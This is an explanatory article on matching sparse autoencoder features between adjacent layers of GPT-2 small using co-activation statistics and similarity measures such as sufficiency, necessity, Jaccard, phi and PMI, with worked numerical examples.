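# Linking sparse autoencoder features across adjacent layers of a language model by co-activation

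## Why features from different layers have to be linked

A language model turns text into predictions through a stack of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent and how the model computes with them. One of their main tools, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), breaks the state at one layer into thousands of features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as a surname, a date format or the word "panic". Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so a twelve-layer model ends up with twelve lists of features and no connections between them.

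Co-activation matching links features in adjacent layers by measuring which ones are active on the same tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, October 2024) sets out the method for every pair of adjacent layers in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The paper's percentages describe that model and may not hold for the far larger models in use today.

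### The residual stream

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It starts by looking up a vector of 768 numbers for each token. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both layers add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream.

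Write $h_\ell$ for the stream as it enters block $\ell$. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the block does this:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Each block adds the outputs of its attention layer and MLP to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus all the outputs added so far. A block's output therefore stays in the stream until a later block cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this by outputting the negative of their input.

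The main reason to expect features in adjacent layers to correspond is that each layer adds to the residual stream. The stream at layer 5 is the stream at layer 4 plus the output of one attention layer and one MLP, so most of what was in the stream at layer 4 should still be there. This is not guaranteed, however. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the outputs of different blocks have to overlap, and a later output can interfere with an earlier one without cancelling it.

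### One dictionary per layer

The 768 entries of the stream make poor units of analysis, because a single entry tends to vary with several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, by giving each concept a direction in the space and letting the directions overlap. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a small network with an encoder and a decoder:

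$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the stream at one layer on one token, and $z$ is a much longer list with one entry per feature. The function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and its simplest version sets negative values to zero. The entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ on that token, and column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the feature's decoder direction. The reconstruction $\hat{h}$ is therefore a sum of the active features' decoder directions, weighted by their activations, plus a constant. An SAE's dictionary is the set of features it has learned.

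Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error, the part of $h$ that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second is the sum of the activations, weighted by $\lambda$, which encourages the SAE to use few features at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that counting the active features would be a more direct penalty, but the count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. An SAE could reduce the summed penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its decoder directions to compensate. Researchers typically prevent this by holding every decoder direction at length one.

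*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper to apply this recipe, using models such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia-70M. The most relevant dictionaries here come from *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024), which released twelve SAEs, one for the stream entering each block. Each has 24,576 features, 32 times the number of dimensions in the stream. On an average token, about 12 features are active at layer 0 and about 71 at layer 9. The reconstructions account for 99% of the variance at layer 0 and 91% at layer 10, so they always miss part of the stream. The notation 4/3465 means feature 3465 at layer 4, counting both from zero.

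### Why the numbers do not match

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, labels feature 100 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small "names of Colombian cycling events and riders". We can't infer from this label what feature 100 in layer 5 responds to, because each layer has its own dictionary and a feature's position in it is arbitrary.

A made-up case shows the problem at a size one can take in. Suppose two adjacent layers each had a dictionary of just three features:

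| Number | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | words for fear, in any language | "bank" in sentences about money |
| 1 | the word "bank" | French words for fear |
| 2 | French words | words for fear, in any language |

Pairing by number would match fear with money and "bank" with French fear. The one exact match, between 4/0 and 5/2, would go unnoticed.

Nothing in the training rules this out. On the French word *peur*, the layer-4 activations might be (1.5, 0, 0.8), and the reconstruction would be 1.5 times the fear direction plus 0.8 times the French direction, plus the constant. Now renumber the features so that French comes first, then fear, then "bank". The activations become (0.8, 1.5, 0), the decoder directions move to the same new positions, and the weighted sum is the vector it was before. In general, for any permutation matrix $P$ (a matrix that only reorders a list),

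$$W_{\mathrm{dec}}P^{\top}\,\sigma\big(P(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})\big) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

The equality holds because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result, and $P^{\top}$ undoes $P$. The sparsity penalty is a sum, so it doesn't depend on order either. Three features can be numbered in six equally good ways, and 24,576 features in 24,576 factorial ways. The numbering that training produces depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. Peter and Søgaard (2025) use this freedom in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*. They sort the features of a finished SAE by importance and keep only the first few thousand, which would make no sense if the original order carried information.

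Features would be numbered differently even in two SAEs for the same layer. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a theorem that, under idealised assumptions, an SAE trained on a full set of activations and one trained on a random part of it approach the same features, but only "up to permutation", meaning that the order can differ. There is even less reason for the order to match between different layers. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, checked this on Gemma 2, a Google model, by comparing the weights of features that had the same number at neighbouring layers. The mismatch was high in every part of the SAE.

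Matching features by their labels can fail because the labels can be wrong. In GPT-2 small, features 3/7661 and 4/19195 both respond to the letters "aur", and their activations are almost perfectly correlated. But GPT-3.5, which wrote the labels, described 3/7661 as names followed by a country or position and 4/19195 as the word "aur". Balcells and colleagues found the error by noticing the correlation and checking the tokens on which each feature was most active.

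### What tracing a computation requires

Suppose an analyst finds that feature 5/1 in the toy example, French words for fear, affects the model's next prediction, and wants to know where the feature came from. The table shows this, but not in the row with the same number. Feature 5/1 is active when 4/0 (fear) and 4/2 (French) are both active, so the model seems to have built it from those two in the block between the layers. The residual stream simply carried the fear feature forward, from 4/0 to 5/2. The "bank" feature became narrower. Feature 5/0 responds to only some of the tokens that activate 4/1, presumably because the attention layer brought in information from the surrounding words. If the layer-5 dictionary were larger, it might also have had a river-bank feature, and 4/1 would then have split in two. The general French feature, 4/2, has no counterpart at layer 5.

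That last case is ambiguous. The block may have cancelled the French direction, or the direction may still be in the stream while the layer-5 SAE has no feature for it. An unmatched feature shows that the two SAEs' dictionaries differ, but not necessarily that the model added or removed a direction. Balcells and colleagues use neutral words for these outcomes: a feature is *passed through* if the next layer has a very similar one, *disappears* if the next layer has none, and *appears* if the previous layer had none.

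Researchers usually describe a computation inside a model as a circuit, a graph whose nodes are features or model components and whose edges represent the flow of information between them. Twelve separate SAEs provide close to 295,000 nodes but no edges. A feature that persists through six layers is also counted six times, under six unrelated numbers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* proposes training a single SAE on all layers at once because it is difficult to follow information through separately trained dictionaries. Another option is to match features by comparing their decoder directions between layers. Both methods have drawbacks, and neither uses information about when features are active together.

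### Links over a corpus and links on one prompt

The toy link between features 4/1 ("bank") and 5/0 ("bank" with money) describes a pattern across a body of text. Over millions of tokens, 5/0 is active only where 4/1 is active too. In the sentence "The bank was muddy after the flood," 4/1 is active on the second word but 5/0 is not, so the link plays no part in what the model does with that sentence, though it still holds across the corpus. Conversely, a feature can have a strong effect on another in one unusual prompt, and that effect can vanish in an average over ordinary text.

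Much circuit research studies single prompts. Barez and colleagues describe query-level circuit discovery, which traces the features behind a model's decision on one input. They distinguish it from the search for capability circuits, which looks for the components that reproduce a behaviour, such as comparing numbers, across a dataset. A corpus-wide feature graph is broader than either because it isn't built around a particular prompt or behaviour. In earlier work, Samuel Marks and others computed causal relationships between the features active on a given prompt. Balcells and colleagues contrast this with their own graph, which covers all features and relies on what they call "cheaper correlational measures".

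A corpus-wide link shows that two features generally activate together, but it depends on the corpus, because a pair that always activates together in news articles may not do so in computer code. The link also doesn't show that the earlier feature causes the later one to activate. Testing that requires intervening in the model, for example by ablation, which means setting the earlier feature to zero and measuring what changes downstream.

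### Matching by shared tokens

Linking features by co-activation requires only the model, the two SAEs and some text. The method runs the text through the model and records which features are active at layer 4 and which at layer 5 for every token. If 4/0 and 5/2 both respond to words for fear, they will be active on nearly the same tokens, whatever their numbers and labels. Every pair of an upstream (earlier-layer) and a downstream (later-layer) feature gets a score for how well their activations agree. These scores form the similarity matrix, which has a row for each upstream feature and a column for each downstream one, and the pairs with high scores are linked. Bloom suggested something close to this when releasing the GPT-2 dictionaries, listing co-occurrence between layers and redundancy between nearby SAEs as small projects for newcomers. Balcells and colleagues then applied the method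 to all 11 pairs of adjacent layers, or about 6.6 billion pairs of features.

Counting how often two features are active together is informative because features are sparse. By Bloom's figures, about 33 features are active on an average token at layer 4 and about 44 at layer 5, so an average feature is active on roughly 1,350 tokens in a million at layer 4 and 1,770 at layer 5. If two such features were independent, they would both be active on only two or three tokens in that million, so chance would not explain a pair that coincides on a thousand.

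Features that often activate together may still not match. Two features that both favour sports reports will coincide far more often than chance predicts, even if one responds to team names and the other to scores. Counting co-activations can also miss a real connection, because attention moves information between tokens. A feature active on "not" may help produce a layer-5 feature on the next word, and counting shared tokens will never link the two.

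## Recording which features fire together

Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through GPT-2 small and recorded which features in each of the 12 SAEs were active on each token. The text came from the Pile, which mixes web pages with books, scientific papers, code and other material. According to *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom trained the SAEs on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, which contains only web pages. A feature for code may therefore be active more often in the Pile than in training.

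The model processes the text in batches of 32 sequences of 128 tokens each. Each batch has 4,096 tokens, so 10 million tokens take about 2,440 batches. For each token, every layer's SAE produces 24,576 activations, nearly all of them zero.

The first token of each sequence needs special care because it can inflate co-activation counts. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a study of SAEs on GPT-2 small and larger models, found that the residual stream vector at the first position is more than ten times as long as at other positions, except in the earliest layers and the last layer. Ten million tokens in sequences of 128 include about 78,000 first positions, so two features that both respond to that unusual vector would fire together about 78,000 times, whatever else they respond to. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom had a similar problem when they studied co-occurring features within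 single layers of Gemma 2 2B. The marker that opens a text caused so much co-occurrence that they left special tokens out of the counts.

### What counts as active

An SAE's activations are zero or positive, so the simplest rule is to call a feature active whenever its activation is above zero. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti et al., 2026) used this rule to match features between two models. However, a feature can activate weakly on tokens unrelated to its usual subject, and the rule gives these activations the same weight as strong ones.

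To reduce this noise, Clarke and colleagues ignored activations of 1.5 or less in GPT-2 small. A fixed cutoff works badly because maximum activations vary widely between features, as Balcells and colleagues found. One feature might never reach a given cutoff while another almost always exceeds it. The same cutoff also tends to be less strict at the later layer, because vectors in the residual stream generally get longer with depth.

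Balcells and colleagues instead set a separate cutoff for each feature. They found its maximum activation over 17.5 million tokens and counted the feature as active when it reached at least 20% of that maximum. Suppose the two fear features from the toy example, 4/0 and 5/2, had these activations, with their maxima on the word "fear":

| Token | 4/0 | 5/2 |
|---|---|---|
| fear | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| dread | 5.0 | 11.0 |
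| worry | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| storm | 0.3 | 1.8 |

With a fixed cutoff of 1.5, feature 4/0 is active on two of these tokens and feature 5/2 on all four, so they seem a poor match. Under the 20% rule, the cutoffs are 1.6 for 4/0 and 4.0 for 5/2, and both features are active only on "fear" and "dread".

The weakness of the 20% rule is that a single token sets each feature's cutoff. If 5/2 reached 60 on one garbled string in the corpus, its cutoff would rise to 12. "Dread" would no longer count, and the overlap would fall from two tokens to one, even though the feature's response to ordinary words had not changed. The maximum can also rise as more text is sampled, so two analysts with different amounts of text may use different cutoffs for the same feature.

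*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a feature that turns up repeatedly in SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small and is active on about 30% of tokens. Its activation is usually between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token of a text and much lower on other tokens. The 20% rule would set the cutoff at about 2.9 and discard anything weaker. That does no harm here, because the researchers found no pattern they could interpret in the weaker activations. But if a feature for legal terms also had a huge activation on first tokens, the same rule could discard most of its activations on legal terms.

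One remedy is to replace the maximum with a high percentile of the feature's activations, which a few extreme values barely affect. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) calibrated a cutoff for each feature on 5 million tokens, balancing false positives against false negatives. The 20% figure is also arbitrary, and Balcells and colleagues used 10% in a separate test of reconstruction error. The choice affects three of their four similarity measures because they count active tokens. The fourth, Pearson correlation, uses the activations themselves and needs no cutoff.

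Researchers also differ on what it means for two features to be active together. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) counted two features as co-occurring if both had activations above 1 anywhere in the same block of 256 tokens. This suited the paper's aim of finding broad groups, such as features for code and mathematics. It is too coarse for matching features between layers, because any two features that tend to fire on sports reports would co-occur in almost every one. Balcells and colleagues required both features to be active on the same token, which misses links that attention makes between different tokens.

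### Running totals instead of stored activations

Twelve SAEs, each with 24,576 features, produce about 3 trillion activations over 10 million tokens, which would take 12 terabytes to store at four bytes per number. Balcells and colleagues avoided storing them by working on one pair of layers at a time and keeping only running totals. They updated the totals after each batch, then discarded the activations.

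Totals are enough because none of the scores depends on the order of the tokens. The three count-based measures need only the number of tokens on which the upstream feature is active, the number on which the downstream feature is active, and the number on which both are. Pearson correlation looks harder, since it compares each activation with the feature's mean, which isn't known until the last batch. But for activations $x_t$ and $y_t$ on $n$ tokens,

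$$\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y}) = \sum_t x_t y_t - n\,\bar{x}\,\bar{y}$$

so the program can add up the products as it goes and correct for the means at the end. The same works for the squares. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) used this method to correlate individual neurons over 100 million tokens, keeping four running lists and one matrix of products.

This shortcut loses little precision when features are sparse. The usual objection to it is that subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers can lose much of the precision. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, though, the correction subtracted from its sum of squares is at most a thousandth of that sum.

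In outline, the procedure for one pair of layers is:

```
First pass, 17.5 million tokens:
    max[i] = largest activation of each feature i

Second pass, 10 million tokens:
    set all totals to zero
    for each batch of 32 x 128 tokens:
        U = upstream activations          (4,096 x 24,576)
        D = downstream activations        (4,096 x 24,576)
        A = 1 where U > 0 and U >= 0.2 * max, otherwise 0
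        B = 1 where D > 0 and D >= 0.2 * max, otherwise 0

        n                    += 4,096
        count_up, count_down += column sums of A, B
        both                 += transpose(A) * B
        sum_up, sum_down     += column sums of U, D
        sq_up, sq_down       += column sums of U^2, D^2
        products             += transpose(U) * D

    compute the four scores for every pair from the totals
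    replace every score below 0.1 with 0
```

The line that updates `both` multiplies two matrices, and each cell of the result is the number of tokens in the batch on which one upstream and one downstream feature are both active. The condition `U > 0` handles dead features, which never activate. Their maximum is zero, so without the condition they would count as active on every token.

Number formats can also cause errors. Nagaraj and colleagues stored the ones and zeros in bfloat16, a two-byte format that saves memory, but kept the totals in the four-byte float32. A bfloat16 total that grew by ones would stop at 256, because the format has too few digits to represent 257 and rounds it down. Float32 is exact for whole numbers up to about 16.8 million, which is enough for any count taken across 10 million tokens. They also computed the matrix in strips of 512 columns to fit the work into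 the memory of one graphics card.

Storing the activations is practical if the program skips the zeros, which reduces the space needed to far less than 12 terabytes. By Bloom's figures, about 505 features are active on an average token across all 12 layers. Ten million tokens would then give about 5 billion non-zero activations, or about 40 gigabytes at eight bytes each for the value and its position. With the activations on disk, an analyst could try a different cutoff without running the model again, whereas keeping only running totals requires choosing the cutoff in advance.

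### The size of the matrices

The similarity matrix for one pair of layers has 24,576², or about 604 million, cells, and the 11 matrices together have 6.6 billion. With four measures, the total is 26.6 billion numbers, or 106 gigabytes at four bytes each, which is close to the roughly 100 gigabytes that Balcells and colleagues give. Comparing every layer with every other would take six times as much space. Storage also grows with the square of the dictionary size. For two SAEs with 65,536 features each, a single matrix would have 4.3 billion cells.

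Most of the scores are close to zero. Balcells and colleagues set every score below 0.1 to zero, because they are unlikely to reflect a strong connection and the later steps of the analysis don't use them. This also makes the matrices much easier to compress, since a file can list only the remaining scores and their positions.

This step removes all negative correlations, but that loses little information. If two features are each active on one token in a thousand and never on the same token, their correlation is only about −0.001. The step loses more when many upstream features each contribute a little. Suppose a downstream feature for country names is active whenever any of 50 upstream features, one per country, is active. Each upstream feature covers about 2% of the downstream feature's active tokens. That share is its necessity score, so the step sets all 50 necessity scores to zero.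 It would keep all 50 sufficiency scores, because sufficiency is the share of the upstream feature's active tokens on which the downstream feature is also active, and here that share is close to 1.

### How many tokens are enough

Some co-activations are coincidences. If two features are unrelated, with activation densities $p_u$ and $p_d$, the expected number of tokens on which both are active in a sample of $N$ is

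$$E = N\,p_u\,p_d$$

Bloom describes a healthy SAE as one where most features have densities between about 0.00001 or 0.0001 and 0.001. For two features of equal density, the formula gives:

| Density of each feature | Active tokens in 10 million | Chance co-activations in 2 million | In 10 million | In 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10,000 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 |
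| 0.00001 | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

To test whether their sample was large enough, Balcells and colleagues counted the pairs that never fired together, which they defined as co-activating 10 or fewer times. They chose this threshold to avoid spurious correlations based on a few tokens. How strict it is depends heavily on the features' density. Two unrelated features of density 0.001 co-activate 10 times on average in 10 million tokens, and exceed 10 about 42% of the time. If the density is 0.0001, we wouldn't expect even one of 604 million unrelated pairs to exceed 10 by chance.

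Ten million tokens are plenty for finding close matches between features in this range. Two features of density 0.0001 that always activate together would do so on 1,000 tokens, compared with an expected 0.1 by chance. The sample is too small for much rarer features. A feature of density 0.000001 is active on only 10 of the tokens, so even a perfect match would be counted as never firing together.

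Partial overlaps also need more data than perfect ones. If a downstream feature is active on half of an upstream feature's tokens, an estimate from 1,000 active tokens will typically be off by 1.6 percentage points, and an estimate from 10 active tokens by 16. These margins are too small because they assume that each token is independent evidence. For example, ten co-activations in ten copies of the same licence notice provide little more evidence than one.

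For layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of feature pairs never fired together in 2 million tokens, and 86% never did in 10 million. The larger sample gave far more pairs enough co-activations to measure, but most of the additional pairs can't be matches. The remaining 14% in the larger sample come to about 85 million pairs, or roughly 3,400 downstream features for each upstream feature.

Balcells and colleagues then recomputed the Pearson matrix with 100 million tokens and compared it with the one from 10 million. The empty entries, which the study attributes to pairs that never co-activated, overlapped by 97.7%, and the scores differed by 0.00019 on average. The researchers concluded that 10 million tokens were enough; using billions would have taken too long.

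The small average difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the scores are close to zero in both versions. If 100,000 strong scores had each changed by 0.5, the average difference over 604 million cells would have risen by less than 0.0001. Comparing only the pairs that scored above 0.1 would be a better test, because only those pairs become links.

The overlap in empty entries is higher than the chance formula predicts. Two unrelated features of density 0.0001 have a 90% chance of never coinciding in 10 million tokens but only a 37% chance in 100 million, so many of the entries that were empty at 10 million tokens should have been filled by 100 million. One likely reason is that features often exclude each other. A token can't be both "sheep" and "Tuesday", and Clarke and colleagues found that many pairs within a layer co-occur far less often than chance predicts. Dead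 features may be another reason. In Bloom's SAEs, 20% of the features at layer 0 and 17% at layer 1 are dead, which leaves a third of the entries for that pair of layers empty regardless of the amount of text.

Other studies have used samples of 5 million to 100 million tokens, and sparser units need larger samples. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) used 5 million tokens to correlate neurons, which are active far more often than SAE features. Levinson measured co-occurrence between features of the same SAE in two models. In GPT-2 large, with 20,480 features, 64 active per token and a sample of 35 million tokens, two unrelated features of average density would coincide about 340 times. In Gemma 2 9B, with 65,536 features, 100 active per token and 5 million tokens, they would coincide only about 12 times. Levinson called the Gemma scan underpowered and treated its results as suggestive.

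Very dense features have the opposite problem, because they can get high scores by chance, and using more text won't lower them. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens will both be active on a quarter of them. Their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens where both are active divided by the number where at least one is, would be 0.33. Nagaraj and colleagues matched each of 12,288 features in one model to its best match in another and found Jaccard scores between 0.23 and 0.41, with 99.98% of them above 0.35. They interpreted this as strong alignment between the two models, but left the comparison with randomly chosen pairs to future work. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the apparent alignment is due to chance.

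## Measuring how similar two features' activations are

A similarity measure turns the running totals for a pair of features into one score. Researchers in various sciences have devised about 80 such measures, according to *CooccurrenceAffinity*, a paper on software for analysing co-occurrence. The choice matters because the same pair of features can score 0.95 on one measure and 0.37 on another.

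### Five scores from one table

Suppose an upstream feature responds to the word "bank" and a downstream feature to "bank" in sentences about money, like 4/1 and 5/0 in the toy example but with less tidy counts. Over 10 million tokens, the upstream feature is active on 1,000, the downstream feature on 400, and both on 380:

| | Downstream active | Downstream inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream active | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |
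| Upstream inactive | 20 | 9,998,980 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 400 | 9,999,600 | 10,000,000 |

Write $n_u$ and $n_d$ for the number of tokens on which the upstream and downstream features are active, $n_{ud}$ for the number on which both are, and $N$ for the total. The three count-based measures that Balcells and colleagues used don't need $N$:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u} = \frac{380}{1000} = 0.38, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_d} = \frac{380}{400} = 0.95$$

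$$\text{Jaccard similarity} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u+n_d-n_{ud}} = \frac{380}{1020} = 0.37$$

The names "sufficiency" and "necessity" come from logic. A sufficiency of 1 means the downstream feature is active whenever the upstream one is, and a necessity of 1 means the downstream feature is active only when the upstream one is. The denominator of the Jaccard formula is the number of tokens where at least one of the two features is active.

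The other two measures compare the overlap with what chance would produce. Let $p_u$, $p_d$ and $p_{ud}$ be the three counts divided by $N$. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two lists of ones and zeros that record when each feature is active:

$$\varphi = \frac{p_{ud}-p_u p_d}{\sqrt{p_u(1-p_u)\,p_d(1-p_d)}} = 0.60$$

Independent features have an expected overlap of $p_u p_d$, so subtracting it gives them a score of about zero, however common they are. Levinson computed φ for about 209 million pairs of features within one SAE. Three quarters of the pairs were slightly negative, and the most strongly co-activating pairs reached only about 0.13. A score of 0.60 would be very unusual within one SAE. The sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from using two features for the same job, but nothing discourages SAEs for different layers from learning near-copies of each other's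 features.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between the actual overlap and the expected one:

$$\text{PMI} = \ln\frac{p_{ud}}{p_u p_d} = \ln\frac{380}{0.04} = \ln 9500 \approx 9.2 \text{ nats}$$

These two features share 9,500 times as many tokens as the 0.04 expected by chance. PMI is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. *ISBC* (2026), which turns text embeddings into short binary codes, points out that PMI and φ always have the same sign. If two features never co-activate, their PMI is minus infinity, so a program that uses PMI needs a special rule for those pairs.

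### Why the scores disagree

Necessity is high because nearly every token that activates the money feature also activates the "bank" feature. Sufficiency is low because the "bank" feature activates on 620 other tokens, with river banks, blood banks and other uses of the word. Jaccard similarity is also low because it cannot exceed the lower of these two scores. For rare features, φ is very close to the geometric mean of sufficiency and necessity, which here is $\sqrt{0.38 \times 0.95} = 0.60$.

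A Jaccard score of 0.37 looks weak, but these two features could hardly have scored higher. They can't share more tokens than the rarer feature has, and the tokens where at least one is active can't number fewer than the commoner feature has. Therefore

$$\text{Jaccard similarity} \le \frac{\min(n_u,n_d)}{\max(n_u,n_d)} = \frac{400}{1000} = 0.40$$

A similar limit applies to φ. If the downstream feature is the rarer one, $p_{ud}$ is at most $p_d$, and substituting that into the formula gives

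$$\varphi \le \sqrt{\frac{p_d(1-p_u)}{p_u(1-p_d)}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_d}{p_u}} = 0.63$$

The approximation holds for rare features, whose densities are close to zero. Dividing each score by its ceiling would raise the Jaccard score from 0.37 to 0.93, but it would also give a perfect score to any pair in which one feature's tokens all lie within the other's, even if they are only a small fraction of the other's tokens. The low raw score correctly indicates that the two features are different.

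The next table compares the worked pair with five others, all over 10 million tokens:

| Relationship | Upstream | Downstream | Both | Sufficiency | Necessity | Jaccard | φ | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same feature | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.2 |
| Specialisation (worked pair) | 1,000 | 400 | 380 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 9.2 |
| Generalisation | 400 | 1,000 | 380 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 9.2 |
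| Partial overlap | 1,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 8.7 |
| One shared token | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 11.5 |
| Unrelated, upstream very common | 3,000,000 | 400 | 120 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

An analyst can use Jaccard similarity or φ to check whether two features are the same, since both measures approach 1 only if sufficiency and necessity both do. Neither measure helps much in classifying pairs with lower scores, because specialisation, generalisation and partial overlap all have a φ of 0.60 and similar Jaccard scores.

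Sufficiency and necessity together distinguish these cases. High necessity with low sufficiency suggests that the downstream feature is a specialised version of the upstream one. High sufficiency with low necessity suggests generalisation, as when a feature for one country feeds into a feature for country names. PMI can't distinguish these cases, because it is 9.2 for both a perfect match and the worked pair.

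Balcells and colleagues compared their measures by eye. For each measure, they took downstream features with exactly two high-scoring upstream features and judged whether the three labels made sense together. Sufficiency linked two features about web browsers to a third. Jaccard similarity linked a feature for political parties and one for events, possibly including the word "party", to one for the Communist Party. They concluded that necessity and sufficiency gave more straightforward connections.

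The ceiling on Jaccard scores may explain part of that result. Two upstream features that never fire together can both have a sufficiency of 1 with the same downstream feature, but they can't both have a Jaccard score above 0.5. Looking for groups of three therefore favours the one-directional measures, and the test gives little evidence about which measure is best for finding a feature's single counterpart.

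A related measure, the Dice coefficient $2n_{ud}/(n_u+n_d)$, always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard similarity. It is 0.54 for the worked pair. The Dice coefficient is the same as the F1 score from machine learning, which Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) use in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* to define when an SAE has recovered a feature's activations.

The overlap coefficient divides the number of tokens on which both features activate by the smaller of the two features' token counts, so it equals the higher of sufficiency and necessity. It finds nested features but doesn't show which one contains the other. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tried this measure, under the name conditional occurrence, to find unexpected associations between features in the same documents. So many pairs scored highly that it was hard to choose a threshold, and the researchers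 mainly used a normalised form of PMI instead.

### Very common and very rare features

A very common upstream feature has substantial necessity with almost every downstream feature. In the last row of the table, the upstream feature is active on 30% of all tokens, so by chance alone it would be active on about 30% of any downstream feature's tokens. An upstream feature that was always active would have a necessity of 1 with every downstream feature. Sufficiency is inflated in the same way when the downstream feature is very common.

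Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity partly for this reason. A few of their features were active on very many tokens, and they wanted to discount co-occurrence that arises only because one feature is almost always active. In the last row of the table, the Jaccard similarity is 0.00004.

Jaccard similarity fails when both features are common. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022) shows that a score of 0.6 can indicate a strong positive association for one pair of species and a strong negative one for another. For two features that are each active on 80% of tokens, chance gives a Jaccard score of 0.67, so 0.6 would mean that they are active together less often than chance predicts. For features active on one token in a thousand, chance gives only 0.0005, so the problem affects only the densest features in an SAE.

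Mainali and colleagues propose using the logarithm of an odds ratio, which doesn't depend on how common the species are. The ratio is the odds that one species is present where the other is present, divided by the odds that it is present where the other is absent. Their reanalysis of plant records from 16 Italian islands reversed several trends that an earlier study had found with Jaccard similarity. The worked pair would score about 12.6. The odds ratio has a serious flaw as a test for matching features, because it becomes infinite whenever all of one feature's tokens lie within the other's. Two identical features therefore get the same score as a broad feature paired with a tiny part of it.

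Significance tests don't solve the matching problem either. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* provides a test for Jaccard scores, on the grounds that a raw score has no probabilistic interpretation. Any reasonable test would find that the worked pair activates together more often than chance predicts, but it would find the same for features that merely favour the same kind of text, such as one for team names and one for scores.

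PMI is least reliable for rare features. In the table, two features that share one of their ten tokens score 11.5, higher than two that agree on all 1,000 tokens. A perfect match between features active on 100,000 tokens each would score only 4.6. *ISBC* built a graph from every pair with a positive PMI, which is manageable for its 16 binary features. With dictionaries as large as those for GPT-2 small, a single shared token would often be enough to create a link. If the pair in the worked example had shared only one token, its PMI would still have been 3.2.

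Normalised PMI divides PMI by $-\ln p_{ud}$, so that every perfect match scores 1. The pair in the worked example scores 0.90, but the pair with one shared token still scores 0.71, so normalised PMI also needs a minimum number of co-activations.

The most common mistake with Jaccard similarity is to overlook a rare feature's connection to a common one. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a new type of SAE had learned features that ordinary SAEs lack. It classed a feature as novel if its best Jaccard score against a set of ordinary SAEs was below 0.1, and acknowledged that rarity inflates the count of novel features. If a new feature is one-eleventh as common as an old one, their Jaccard score can't exceed about 0.09, even if the new feature is active only where the old one is. The test could therefore class the new feature as novel when it might be a more specialised version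 of the old one.

### Correlating the activation values

Pearson correlation, unlike the count-based measures, gives strong activations more weight than weak ones. If $x_t$ and $y_t$ are the upstream and downstream activations on token $t$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})^2\,\sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2}}$$

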